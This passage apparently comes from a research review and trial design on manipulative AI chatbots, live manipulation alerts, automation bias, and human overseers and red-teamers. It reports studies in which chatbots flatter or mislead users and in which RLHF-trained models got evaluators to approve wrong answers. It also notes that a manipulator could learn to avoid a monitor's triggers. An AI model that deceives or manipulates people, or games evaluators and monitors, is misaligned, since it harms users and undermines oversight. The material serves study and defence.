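Only the live alert without a required reply had a statistically significant effect after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Among people who received this alert, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those who had no help. In groups of 30, that is about 4 people compared with 15.

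The other three versions may still have worked, since each reduced the average and both briefings came fairly close to significance (p = 0.073). The experiment also did not establish that the dismissible alert was better than the one requiring a reply, because the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Ranking the four versions would require much larger groups.

### Why a required reply might not help

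Earlier research gave some reason to expect cognitive forcing to work. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite experiments in which it reduced overreliance on AI more reliably than explanations did, at least when people made one decision at a time. But they also cite a study of 373 people in which three versions of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements about whether psychiatric patients might become violent.

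They suggest that typing a reply competes with the conversation for attention, or that people use the reply to talk themselves into the choice they already preferred. Both explanations are untested. A simpler one is that the task was possibly too easy to get around, since the reply could be any length and say anything. Other kinds of friction may work better. They cite security research in which a warning design that temporarily blocked risky actions made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

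### Resistance without flagging

Flagging was rare in every group. People who got the live alert followed suggestions less often, but they didn't flag more or report noticing more dark patterns afterwards. This suggests an alert can protect people without making them better at recognising manipulation, which is useful if many people are bad at recognising it and don't know it.

The flagging results need some caution, though, because someone whose screen already shows a barking dog has little reason to click a flag as well. This might explain why the group that had to respond to the dog flagged least. The final questionnaire is better evidence because it asked everyone directly, but groups of 30 could have been too small to show a modest difference.

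Skill at spotting misinformation didn't seem to protect people either. Those who scored higher on a test of distinguishing real news from false news flagged slightly more manipulative replies (correlation of 0.19), but did not clearly follow fewer suggestions (−0.07). People who trusted AI more followed slightly more suggestions (0.22) and reported noticing fewer dark patterns (−0.33). The researchers measured trust after the conversation, so the conversation may have affected it.

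Across the whole experiment, people followed suggestions most often when they came with flattery (77%), and they flagged 4% of the flattering replies. They flagged 2% of the replies that slipped in an unrelated topic and 2% of those that encouraged something harmful. They flagged 14% of the replies in which the chatbot claimed human memories or feelings, the highest rate for any pattern, but still followed 73% of the suggestions in those replies. When the chatbot favoured one brand over another, people chose that brand only 29% of the time.

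These percentages don't show that flattery was the most powerful technique. Someone planning a holiday might accept a reasonable suggestion with or without a compliment, and the experiment didn't test the same suggestion without one. The brand choices also differed because people picked between two named options instead of accepting or declining a single suggestion.

### Alerts that reveal the hidden aim

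Smith and colleagues' alerts had a larger effect, and their experiment was more than three times as large. After the chatbot's third reply, people in the alert group had to read a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. People could click to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the possible hidden motive behind it.

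With alerts, people moved 3.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 15.3 points without them, a reduction of 78%. The alerts came only after three replies, so they seem to have worked even though the manipulation had already begun.

This fits the earlier finding that revealing a chatbot's instructions halves its influence, since these alerts also exposed a motive. Smith and colleagues tested the notice, tags and explanations together, so nobody knows which of them caused the effect. Some people may also have reported less change because the interface made it obvious that agreeing with the chatbot was a mistake.

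People's confidence in their opinion rose by about 11 points in both groups, even though the chatbot had moved the opinions of those who received alerts less. Neither the researchers nor Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked people how well they thought they could resist manipulation, so the effect of live alerts on that kind of confidence is unknown.

The alerts lowered people's ratings of how ethical the chatbot was by 0.85 standard deviations, but lowered their intention to follow its advice by less (0.52). Even with alerts on the screen, people went along with the chatbot without objecting in 40.5% of their messages and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. People who went along more often also changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.28), though those who already found the chatbot convincing would have had less reason to object.

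A real product would probably be less effective because it wouldn't have the information that Smith and colleagues' interface had. The chatbot planned its tactic before each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other on 100 replies, and an AI classifier barely agreed with either. The 78% is therefore better understood as what alerts might achieve if someone found a way to detect tactics reliably.

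### False alarms, habituation and reliance on the alert

AI Watchdog had to detect manipulation from the text, and it made mistakes. In the group with dismissible alerts, it missed an average of 1.3 of the ten planned dark patterns and raised about four alerts on the 18 replies meant to be neutral. Human coders found dark patterns in only 2% of the neutral replies they checked, so nearly a third of AI Watchdog's alerts were probably false alarms.

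False alarms matter because neither experiment shows that alerts improve discernment. Smith and colleagues had no honest chatbot for comparison. Poonsiriwong and colleagues included choices after neutral replies, but report only how often people followed the steered suggestions. After hearing the dog bark a dozen times, people might have become more reluctant to accept any suggestion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research on live fact-checking in which a faulty monitor steered people away from accurate information.

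People also stop noticing warnings they see often. According to the research Poonsiriwong and colleagues review, changing a warning's appearance slows this habituation, and people are more likely to disregard warnings that interrupt another task. Both experiments lasted about half an hour, so they can't show whether people would still pay attention to the dog after a month. Most of the 12 people Smith and colleagues interviewed while designing their interface wanted to continue without repeated interruptions, which points to the same problem.

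Relying on the alert could leave people worse off than having no monitor, whereas habituation would only make the alert useless. As a hypothetical example, suppose someone follows 70% of manipulative suggestions without a monitor. With one, they follow 50% of those it flags but 80% of those it misses, because they assume a reply without an alert is safe. If the monitor catches 90% of the attempts, they follow 53% overall. If it catches only 20%, they follow 74%, which is more than they would without it. In this example, the monitor helps only if it catches more than a third of the attempts.

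No one has measured whether people take the absence of an alert to mean that a message is safe. If they do, a manipulator could exploit this by learning which phrases trigger the monitor and avoiding them. Users would then be overconfident in the monitor instead of in themselves. It might help to remind users occasionally that the monitor misses some manipulation, or to test them with manipulative messages it has been set to ignore.

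A monitor also influences the user. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that it comments on another system's words while the user is reading them, so a company could use one to steer people towards its own products. They want independent audits of monitors. They also want monitors to run on the user's own device, because a program that reads every conversation could identify who is easiest to manipulate.

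Smith and colleagues worry that alerts could become a "protective honeypot", reassuring people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. They suggest that an interface should sometimes advise people to start again with another system, ask a person or stop altogether. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't measure how many would have left after the first alert.

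## Red-teamers and overseers of AI systems

No trial seems to have tested awareness training on red-teamers, who probe AI systems for harmful behaviour, or on overseers, who approve or monitor what these systems do. No one seems to have compared how often these people expect to be misled with how often they are. The available evidence comes from forensic experts, students supervising a simulated machine and people judging AI answers, so it applies only indirectly.

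### How the work differs from ordinary use

Unlike most people who ask a chatbot for help, red-teamers expect manipulation, and they have usually provoked it themselves. A red-teamer who instructs a chatbot to talk a lonely customer into spending money knows what to look for in the reply and isn't its real target. This is good practice at recognising manipulation but weak evidence of resistance to it, because the red-teamer had no decision that the reply could have changed. Red-teamers' records of the harmful replies they obtained also leave out any misleading replies they took to be harmless.

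Overseers mostly review sound work. In a hypothetical example, an overseer reads 10,000 replies, of which 20 are manipulative, and flags 75% of the manipulative replies and 5% of the honest ones. The overseer catches 15 manipulative replies, misses 5 and flags 499 honest ones, so only about 3% of the flags are correct. Unless someone else finds the five misses, the overseer will remember 15 successes and many false alarms, but no misses.

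Rare problems are also often the hardest ones. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that when the operator of an automated plant has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload. Operators seldom get the lighter workload. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, people become complacent about automated systems when other tasks compete for their attention. This affects both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

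### Experts' views of their own bias

Forensic experts are expected to be objective, yet in a 2017 survey by Kukucka and colleagues, which Mandel and colleagues cite, they saw much less bias in their own judgements than in those of other experts. In *Anything You Can Do, I Can Do Better*, Zappala, Reed and colleagues (2018) found this blind spot among 80 forensic mental health professionals, who assess people for the courts. Many of them also believed that introspection was a good way to reduce bias.

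Zappala and colleagues tried to make the experts rely less on introspection, but the intervention had no effect. Pronin and Kugler had given students a short article about unconscious influence, which did at least change how the students rated themselves. Professionals may be more attached to introspection because they have used it throughout their careers, or the sample may have been too small to detect a modest change. Neither survey shows that the experts were wrong about themselves, and the wording of such questions may exaggerate the blind spot.

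Knowing more about a subject did not seem to protect people from a persuasive AI in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Participants rated their own knowledge of physics, logic and probability, the main subjects of the questions. Those who rated themselves higher gave more correct answers, which suggests the ratings reflected real knowledge, but they were not noticeably harder to persuade. In probability, they were slightly easier to persuade, though one such result among several could be due to chance. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the finding is weak evidence about people who know a subject very well.

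Need for cognition, a liking for effortful thinking, did correlate with resistance. The AI persuaded people about 4 percentage points less often for each standard deviation they scored higher on this trait. After correction for the number of traits tested, this result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), although the matching result for changes in confidence was clear (p = 0.009). The AI sometimes argued for the right answer, so some of this resistance was to good arguments. Hiring only people who enjoy thinking hard would probably give an organisation a little protection, but far from enough.

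Knowing that a system is unreliable doesn't guarantee resistance to it either. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, students saw the correct answer after each conversation, so those with the always-wrong assistant had seen it fail four times before the last question. They had been unsure about that question, and the assistant still persuaded 61% of them. Afterwards they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. The assistant argued for the right answer to the last question about half the time, so following it was not always a mistake. The researchers estimated that about 40% of such unsure participants would have switched by chance, but the assistant still changed more minds than its record justified.

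These students also couldn't tell why the assistant kept being wrong. On seven-point scales, they rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9). An overseer who couldn't tell the two apart might report a manipulative system as merely inaccurate, and its developers might then correct the errors without looking for the cause.

### Training people on a machine's failures

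Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice. Letting people experience the aid's failures during training can reduce this bias.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested this with 23 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. For half the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and an experimenter told them how well they had detected the faults. The other half saw the aid handle all ten correctly.

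In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% did not notice this fault before it became extremely serious, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the groups did about equally well, with 22% of the warned students and 18% of the others failing to notice it. The warned students had apparently learned from the first failure what the others had learned in training. They could do so because an unreported fault soon pushed the spacecraft's readings far out of range, whereas an overseer misled by an AI system may never see such a sign.

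The training did not protect against a different failure, a wrong diagnosis. When the aid reported a fault at the end of the test but misdiagnosed it, 74% of the students followed the diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory with the opposite pattern. People whose aid had given wrong diagnoses in training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch more closely for faults it had failed to report.

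Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), used a similar simulation with 88 engineering students. Half of them saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before giving a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
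| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, experiencing one failure reduced the error rate from 20.4% to 4.5%. Nearly all of the difference came from students who met the final failure after only five correct diagnoses. When it came after 20, there were 3 errors among students who hadn't seen an early failure and 2 among those who had, so the experiment doesn't establish that the protection lasts even through a two-hour session. It may last, since students in the longer sessions who had seen an early failure kept checking slightly more of the relevant information (97% compared with 92%).

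*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These experiments are consistent with that if it means no training removes the bias completely. Warnings alone seem weak, since everyone in both experiments had received one. Experiencing automation failures helps more, but mostly against failures of the same kind. A red-teamer who has spent months provoking flattery from chatbots may therefore be no better at noticing when one leaves out an important fact.

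None of these researchers asked people how often they expected to make mistakes. Reichenbach and colleagues measured trust in the aid, which fell sharply after a failure and then partly recovered. But people can lose trust in a machine without becoming less confident in themselves. An overseer may well think a system is unreliable and still expect to catch all of its errors.

### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

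Overseers of AI have a problem that the students on the simulated spacecraft did not, because developers train language models partly on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more common. If raters sometimes approve answers that only look right, training can make those more common too.

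*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which people had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers about a long text, or the programs it had written, were correct. RLHF did not make the models better at these tasks, but it made people more likely to approve their work. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead people. The models are now old, and people with more time might have caught more errors, though many real reviewers are also short of time.

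Newer models may mislead people in different ways from older ones. Jones and colleagues tested GPT-4.5 and its successor, GPT-5, on the same questions, and the share of conversations containing flattery fell from 40% to 8%. When the models argued for a wrong answer, the share containing misleading statements rose from 66% to 84%, and almost all of these conversations still contained false statements. The researchers had told both models to persuade people, so the figures don't show how often either would mislead anyone unprompted. But an overseer who had learned from GPT-4.5 to watch for flattery would have found much less of it in GPT-5.

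Misleading statements, which may be technically true, are also hard to identify. When two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of the conversations, their agreement on misleading statements was only 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The median for the other categories was 0.62. Both researchers were studying persuasion, and they worked from written transcripts with questions their own team had written. An overseer with less time and no answer key would probably find the task harder.

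Skilled professionals also accept AI output that they could easily have checked. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who gave a court a brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. The lawyers knew how to look up a case but did not do so, and a fluent, confident answer gives people little reason to check.

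### Whether feedback calibrates professionals

There is a good argument that professionals should judge their own resistance better than other people do, because they see many cases and can correct their expectations if they learn the results. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. Red-teamers and overseers could in principle get similar feedback by recording the manipulation they caught and missed.

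Jones and colleagues' experiments support part of this argument. With feedback, the always-wrong assistant's success rate fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. Without feedback, people did not become harder to persuade over time, even though they resisted false claims more often than true ones in the early conversations. They could reject a claim without concluding that the assistant was unreliable. An overseer might similarly reject several bad answers and still trust the system that produced them.

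But feedback helped most when people had knowledge of their own to rely on. After four visible failures, the assistant still persuaded most students who had been unsure of their answer, but in a later experiment it persuaded far fewer of those who had been confident and right. Overseers who review work they could not have done themselves are more like the unsure students, so a record of the system's past errors may not be enough to protect them.

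Overseers may also get feedback on only some of their decisions. If an organisation investigates only the replies that its overseer flags, the overseer in the invented example will learn about 499 false alarms and none of the five misses. The overseer would naturally respond by flagging fewer replies, and so would get worse at catching manipulation with experience, while each investigation seemed to confirm that there was little to catch. Police investigators who judge whether suspects are lying may have a similar problem.

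Practice with complete feedback could probably calibrate professionals for the kinds of manipulation they practise on. They are much less likely to learn from it how they would do against a new kind, because training on the simulated spacecraft had such specific effects.

### Second reviewers and planted test cases

An overseer's sense of being unaffected is therefore weak evidence that they are unaffected. A report of having checked carefully is better evidence, but it can also mislead. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, 11 students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every display they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those five seem to have looked at the information without properly taking it in, so they could honestly have reported that they had checked everything.

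Organisations can instead look at what overseers do. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant information for earlier faults, while those who followed it had looked at 49%. Reichenbach and colleagues asked people afterwards what the readings had been, to find out whether they had understood what they saw. An AI developer could ask reviewers to write down which evidence supported an approval, since a record that they opened a file doesn't show that they read it properly.

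A second reviewer can catch some of the manipulative replies that the first one misses, but will catch fewer if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of manipulative replies. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of these replies will get past both reviewers. If a reply that fools the first reviewer has a 60% chance of fooling the second, 12% will. Shared mistakes are likely when both people read the same persuasive text, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

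Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second would probably help, as would having the second start from the original evidence instead of the AI's account of it. People notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, so a second reviewer might also see that a chatbot had influenced a colleague who felt unaffected. No one seems to have tested these ideas against manipulative AI.

Planted test cases give overseers feedback they otherwise lack. An organisation mixes replies it knows are manipulative into the normal work, then tells reviewers which ones they missed. Reviewers also encounter manipulation more often this way, so they have more reason to stay alert. Some of the planted replies should be honest but look suspicious, so that the test measures whether reviewers can tell manipulative replies from honest ones.

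A good score on a few planted cases is only weak evidence that a reviewer can catch manipulation. A reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 scores 80%, but their true rate could easily be anywhere from 58% to 92%, and that range applies only to manipulation like the planted examples. If the examples are easy, or reviewers learn to recognise how their employer writes them, scores will rise without reviewers getting better at catching real manipulation, and reviewers could become more overconfident than if no one had tested them. The examples therefore need to vary, include subtle omissions as well as obvious flattery, and change when the AI system changes.

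Red-teamers need test cases that they did not provoke. Someone else could give them a mixture of honest and manipulative conversations without saying which is which. This would test whether they can recognise manipulation they weren't expecting, though not whether they can resist it when making their own decisions.

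## How to measure whether training makes people overconfident

A trial could settle the question by asking trained and untrained people how often they expect to give in to a manipulative AI, then counting how often they do. The counting is hard because when someone changes their mind after talking to a manipulative chatbot, nobody can see what they would have thought without the conversation.

### Why one person's change of mind proves little

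Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making Is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI and rated them again. When the AI had a hidden aim, people switched to a harmful financial option in about 60% of cases. People who talked to an assistant meant to help them did so in 28.3% of cases according to the paper's results, or 35.8% according to its abstract. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were about 42% with the hidden aim and 12.8% with the helpful assistant. The manipulation had a large effect on the group, but no one can tell which of the people who switched would have done so anyway.

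Orchinik and Rand faced a similar problem. Their chatbots argued against each person's starting opinion unless it was near the middle of the scale. Someone who happens to give an extreme answer will often give a milder one next time, even without a conversation in between. They therefore rely on the difference between people who had read a warning and people who had not, rather than treating the overall change in opinion as a clean measure of persuasion.

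People can't check a forecast of how many of their choices manipulation will cause, which seems to rule out measuring a calibration gap. Researchers can instead ask people to forecast how often they will choose a worse option when an AI recommends it, which can be observed. The forecast and the outcome then refer to the same event, and comparing the results with those from an honest assistant shows how much the steering changed their choices.

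The trial described here uses choices rather than opinions. Opinions usually have no known best answer, so researchers would have to randomly assign people to a steering or a neutral AI and compare the two groups. This would measure the group's susceptibility but give no individual score to compare with a forecast. Opinions can also be a poor guide to behaviour. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, how much people said they had learned from an approach predicted how far it changed attitudes, but not how many people signed. In the second experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures.

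### The choices and the assistant

Each participant makes ten choices with an assistant's help, for example between savings accounts or phone contracts. The instructions state what the person is looking for, such as the lowest total cost over two years, so one option is clearly best. Participants earn a small bonus each time they pick it. They should also be able to check the facts, as in the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, where the promoted hotel's higher price and lower rating appeared in a real listing.

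The software randomly makes the assistant honest for five of the choices and manipulative for the other five. In every choice, it also randomly marks one of the worse options as the target, which the manipulative assistant promotes. Some options appeal to people for reasons unrelated to the assistant, and random selection keeps that appeal from looking like an effect of steering. Salvi and colleagues also picked their sponsored books at random.

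Some of the steering should be subtle. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to hide its intentions, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but participants' accuracy in identifying promoted books roughly halved, to 9.5%. Some of the steering should also use techniques that the lesson did not cover, in case trainees wrongly expect to resist them as well as the ones they studied.

Researchers would need to test the choices before the trial to check that most people can find the best option unaided. Otherwise, a bad choice would be weak evidence of the assistant's influence. Jones and colleagues tested their 30 questions on 90 students, who got only 47% right, although each question had two possible answers. Hard questions suited their study of how much people rely on AI, but they wouldn't suit this trial. Researchers should also read a sample of the conversations to check that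 the manipulation took place. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, each of two coders found a dark pattern in only 88% of the replies that were supposed to contain one.

### Three lessons and a disguised test

The trial randomly assigns people to three groups, all of which first make the same six practice choices with a manipulative assistant. One group then takes a lesson on manipulation techniques, with honest messages among the examples. Another takes an unrelated lesson of the same length, perhaps on the history of computing. The third takes the manipulation lesson and is the only group told afterward which practice choices they got wrong and how the assistant misled them.

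A few people will resist all six attempts and so have no failure to see. If everyone had a 40% chance of giving in each time, about 5% would resist all six, and the real figure would be higher because some people are harder to manipulate than others. Researchers still need to count these people as part of their group, because leaving them out would compare the more gullible members of that group with everyone in the others.

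The test takes place about four weeks later, because lessons fade, and looks like a separate study of shopping assistants, because people are more careful when they know their resistance is being tested. After making all ten choices, participants see the conversations again, say whether each assistant was trying to mislead them, and rate how sure they are. Researchers can calculate d′ and c from these answers. Asking after each conversation would reveal the study's purpose before participants had finished making their choices.

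A disguised test involves deception, so researchers would need approval from an ethics board. Jones and colleagues stated on their consent form that the study required some deception and that participants would get a full explanation afterwards. Researchers could use a similar form to tell participants that the project has several parts and that their answers will be linked. This might make participants slightly more wary, but in all three groups. Sabour and colleagues screened out people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress, and told participants at the end which options had been best.

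### Asking for predictions

At the end of the lesson, participants answer a question such as "Suppose an AI assistant recommends a worse option to you in ten choices. How many times would you choose it?" They then answer the same question about an average participant who took the same lesson.

The second answer shows how much of the bias blind spot comes from people misjudging themselves. Suppose people in the unrelated-lesson group predict 25% for themselves and 45% for others, and the group's actual rate is 40%. Of the 20-point gap between their predictions, 15 points come from overrating their own resistance and 5 from underrating other people's.

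Asking people to predict their behaviour can also change it. *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) describes an experiment by Steven Sherman on volunteering to collect money for a cancer charity. Of the students who were asked to volunteer without first making a prediction, 4% agreed. Of those who first predicted what they would do, 48% said they would agree, and 31% later did. Their predictions were 17 points too high compared with their own behaviour, but 44 points too high compared with the behaviour of students who had made no prediction. In another study, 51% of students who had predicted their behaviour resisted a chance to cheat on a quiz, compared with 29% of those who had not.

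Spangenberg and Greenwald found a fairly small average effect across 11 studies (a correlation of 0.13), and there was none in a university fundraising campaign. The effect appeared mainly when the action was socially desirable and people had too little experience to predict confidently whether they would do it. Resisting a manipulative AI probably meets both conditions. The four-week delay might not solve the problem either, since health club members who had predicted their attendance went about twice as often as others over the next six months.

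The trial should therefore ask a random half of each group for predictions before the test and the other half only afterward. Each group's calibration gap is then the actual rate in the half asked afterward minus the average prediction in the half asked before. The comparison is fair because both halves are random samples of the same group. Comparing the two halves' actual rates also shows whether making a prediction before the test put people on guard.

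Paying for accurate predictions gives people a reason to answer honestly, but the payment rule can distort their answers. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested a popular rule under which people have the best chance of winning a prize if they report what they really believe. When participants saw the exact chances of winning attached to each answer, they gave more false answers, which tended towards the middle of the scale. One reason may be that a small lie barely lowers the chance of winning. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely has an 84% chance of winning if they say so and an 83% chance if they say 70%. When participants weren't shown these chances, false answers were less common and had no systematic bias.

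In this trial, a pull towards the middle would hide overconfidence, because someone who expected to give way 10% of the time might report 20%. Danz and colleagues found a similar problem when they repeated a well-known experiment on competition. Men were more overconfident than women when participants didn't see the numbers, but not when they did. It would be better to tell people only that an accurate prediction gives them the best chance of a bonus.

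Payment may not be essential. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a comparison by Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon, suggests that elaborate payment rules don't always produce better answers online than simple unpaid questions. Participants who are promised a bonus can also infer that a test will follow, so researchers should be vague about when it will happen and what it will involve. The half of each group that makes no predictions isn't told about a bonus, so the promise doesn't affect its choices.

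### The main result

The main result is how much the calibration gap differs between the technique-lesson group and the unrelated-lesson group. All figures in this table are invented.

| | Unrelated lesson | Technique lesson | Technique lesson and proof of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rate of giving way | 25% | 13% | 31% |
| Chose the target with a manipulative assistant | 40% | 34% | 33% |
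| Calibration gap | 15 points | 21 points | 2 points |
| Chose the target with an honest assistant | 8% | 11% | 8% |
| Difference made by steering | 32 points | 23 points | 25 points |
| d′ | 0.76 | 0.72 | 1.05 |
| c | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

Here the technique lesson made people harder to manipulate and also more overconfident. They gave in to manipulation 6 percentage points less often but expected to give in 12 points less often, so the gap between their actual and expected rates grew by 6 points. People who also saw their own failures gave in about as often as those who had only the lesson, but they predicted their own vulnerability much more accurately.

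Researchers should report how often people make bad choices both with an assistant that steers them and with an honest one, because the difference between the two rates would be misleading on its own. The technique lesson reduced that difference by 9 points and the lesson with proof of failure reduced it by 7, so the technique lesson looks slightly better. But 3 of its 9 points arose because people made more bad choices with the honest assistant. A lesson that made people ignore all advice would also score very well on this measure.

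The values of d′ and c show the same problem. In this example, people who took the unrelated lesson call 30% of the manipulative assistants and 10% of the honest ones misleading. People who took the technique lesson call 45% and 20% misleading, so they are more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. With proof of failure, the figures are 45% and 12%, so people in that group are better at telling them apart.

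### Confidence in single judgements

Researchers can also test for overconfidence in recognising manipulation by asking people how sure they are about each conversation and comparing their answers with their accuracy. In the example, those who took the technique lesson judge 62.5% of the assistants correctly. If they are 80% sure on average, they are 17.5 percentage points too confident. This gap doesn't show whether they are overconfident about resisting manipulation.

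The ratings also measure metacognitive sensitivity, or how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. In Fernandes and colleagues' study of logic problems, people were on average 82% sure when they were right and 77% sure when they were wrong. The average AUC, here the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, was 0.62. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence predicted which answers were right no better than chance.

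That measure tends to rise when people get better at the task itself, which is a drawback when comparing groups. Researchers can allow for this with meta-d′, the d′ that someone would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence ratings if their confidence made full use of the information behind their judgements. If a group has a d′ of 0.72 and a meta-d′ of 0.36, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.5, which means that their confidence reflects their accuracy only as well as expected from people with half their discernment.

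A high ratio doesn't rule out overconfidence, since people can be more confident when they're right than when they're wrong and still be too confident overall. Ten judgements per person are far too few to estimate an individual's meta-d′, so researchers would have to estimate it for each group instead.

### How many people the trial needs

Suppose each person had only one conversation with a manipulative assistant, and a lesson reduced the share who gave way from 40% to 34%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

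n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.34. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the trial would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The result is about 1,010 people per group.

Five such conversations per person provide more information than one, but not five times as much, because someone who gives in once is more likely to do so again. If the correlation between one person's outcomes is 0.2, the required number of people falls to 36% of the original, or about 365 per group.

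Measuring the calibration gap takes more people, because predictions vary too and each part of the gap is measured in only half of each group. If individual predictions have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 6-point change in the gap takes about 1,080 people per group. Asking everyone for a prediction would roughly halve this number, but researchers could no longer tell whether the question had changed people's behaviour. If a fifth of participants don't return for the test, the trial has to start with about 1,350 people per group, or 4,050 in total. That is less than half the number of participants in the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues.

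### How to read the results

The table below compares a trained group with the unrelated-lesson group, assuming that the latter is overconfident to begin with.

| Actual rate | Predicted rate | Gap | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower by the same amount | Same | The lesson protects people, and their extra confidence is justified |
| Lower | Lower by more | Wider | The lesson protects people but makes them more overconfident |
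| Lower | Lower by less, the same or higher | Narrower | The lesson protects people and reduces their overconfidence |
| Same | Lower | Wider | The lesson only makes people feel safer |
| Same | Higher | Narrower | The lesson only makes people more modest |
| Same | Same | Same | The lesson has no effect on either |
| Higher | Lower or the same | Wider | The lesson makes people easier to manipulate without their knowing |
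| Higher | Higher | Depends on which rises more | People are easier to manipulate but at least partly aware of it |

The other measures help explain these outcomes. If people give way to manipulation less often but also make worse choices with an honest assistant, the lesson has probably made them suspicious of all advice. If d′ rises but people give way as often as before, they have learned to recognise manipulation but not to resist it.

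Researchers could test whether a wider gap does any harm by adding two choices at the end, in which participants can pay a few pence of their bonus to see an independent comparison of the options. If trained people buy the comparison less often and make worse choices as a result, their overconfidence has harmed them. A lesson that only makes people more modest might help here, because they could buy the comparison more often.

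### What could go wrong

Participants may give the answers they think researchers want, especially in their predictions, because they make these straight after the lesson. Someone who has just learned to spot manipulation may predict few failures because that seems to be the point of the course, and someone who has just seen their own mistakes may predict many. The bonus should reduce this problem but won't remove it. At the end of the test, researchers should ask people what they thought it was about, but should not exclude those who guessed correctly, since the technique lesson may have helped them guess.

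Unequal dropout could create a false result. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9% of people who got no warning failed to finish, compared with 11.6% of those who learned which side the chatbot would argue for. A lesson that shows people proof of their own failure could drive away even more. Suppose two groups of 1,000 are equally easy to manipulate, and only one gets the lesson. In the group without it, 800 people return and 320 of them (40%) give way. In the group with it, another 100 people drop out, all of whom would have given way, so the rate is 220 out of 700, or 31%. The lesson would appear to have reduced the rate by nearly 9 points even though it had no effect on resistance. Researchers should pay well for the second session and report how the result would change under pessimistic assumptions about the people who left.

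Regression to the mean is the tendency for people with extreme results to get more ordinary ones next time. Someone who gives way 40% of the time in the long run will resist all five manipulative assistants about 8% of the time, and give way to four or five of them about 9% of the time. Even if they correctly predict 40%, they could appear anywhere from 40 points underconfident to 60 points overconfident. If a trainer picked the people with the largest gaps between prediction and result and gave them another lesson, their average gap would probably shrink even if the lesson were useless. Fernandes and colleagues tried to correct for this with a statistical model that separates people's underlying skill from chance variation in their scores. Comparing whole groups formed at random avoids the problem.

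If the trial finds no significant change in the gap, researchers need an equivalence test to show that the lesson left overconfidence unchanged. As in the experiment with flattery labels, they choose in advance the smallest change that would matter, then check whether the 90% confidence interval excludes changes that large in either direction. If the true change is zero, ruling out a change of 6 points takes about 1,200 people per group, and ruling out 3 points takes about 4,800.

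Researchers should choose this limit in percentage points instead of borrowing one from another study. Guo and colleagues used a limit of 0.3 standard deviations to test whether their briefings reduced belief in true claims, and *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* used 0.15. For a single yes-or-no choice that 40% of people get wrong, these limits would be about 15 and 7 percentage points, both larger than the 6-point benefit in the example.

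### Adapting the trial for overseers

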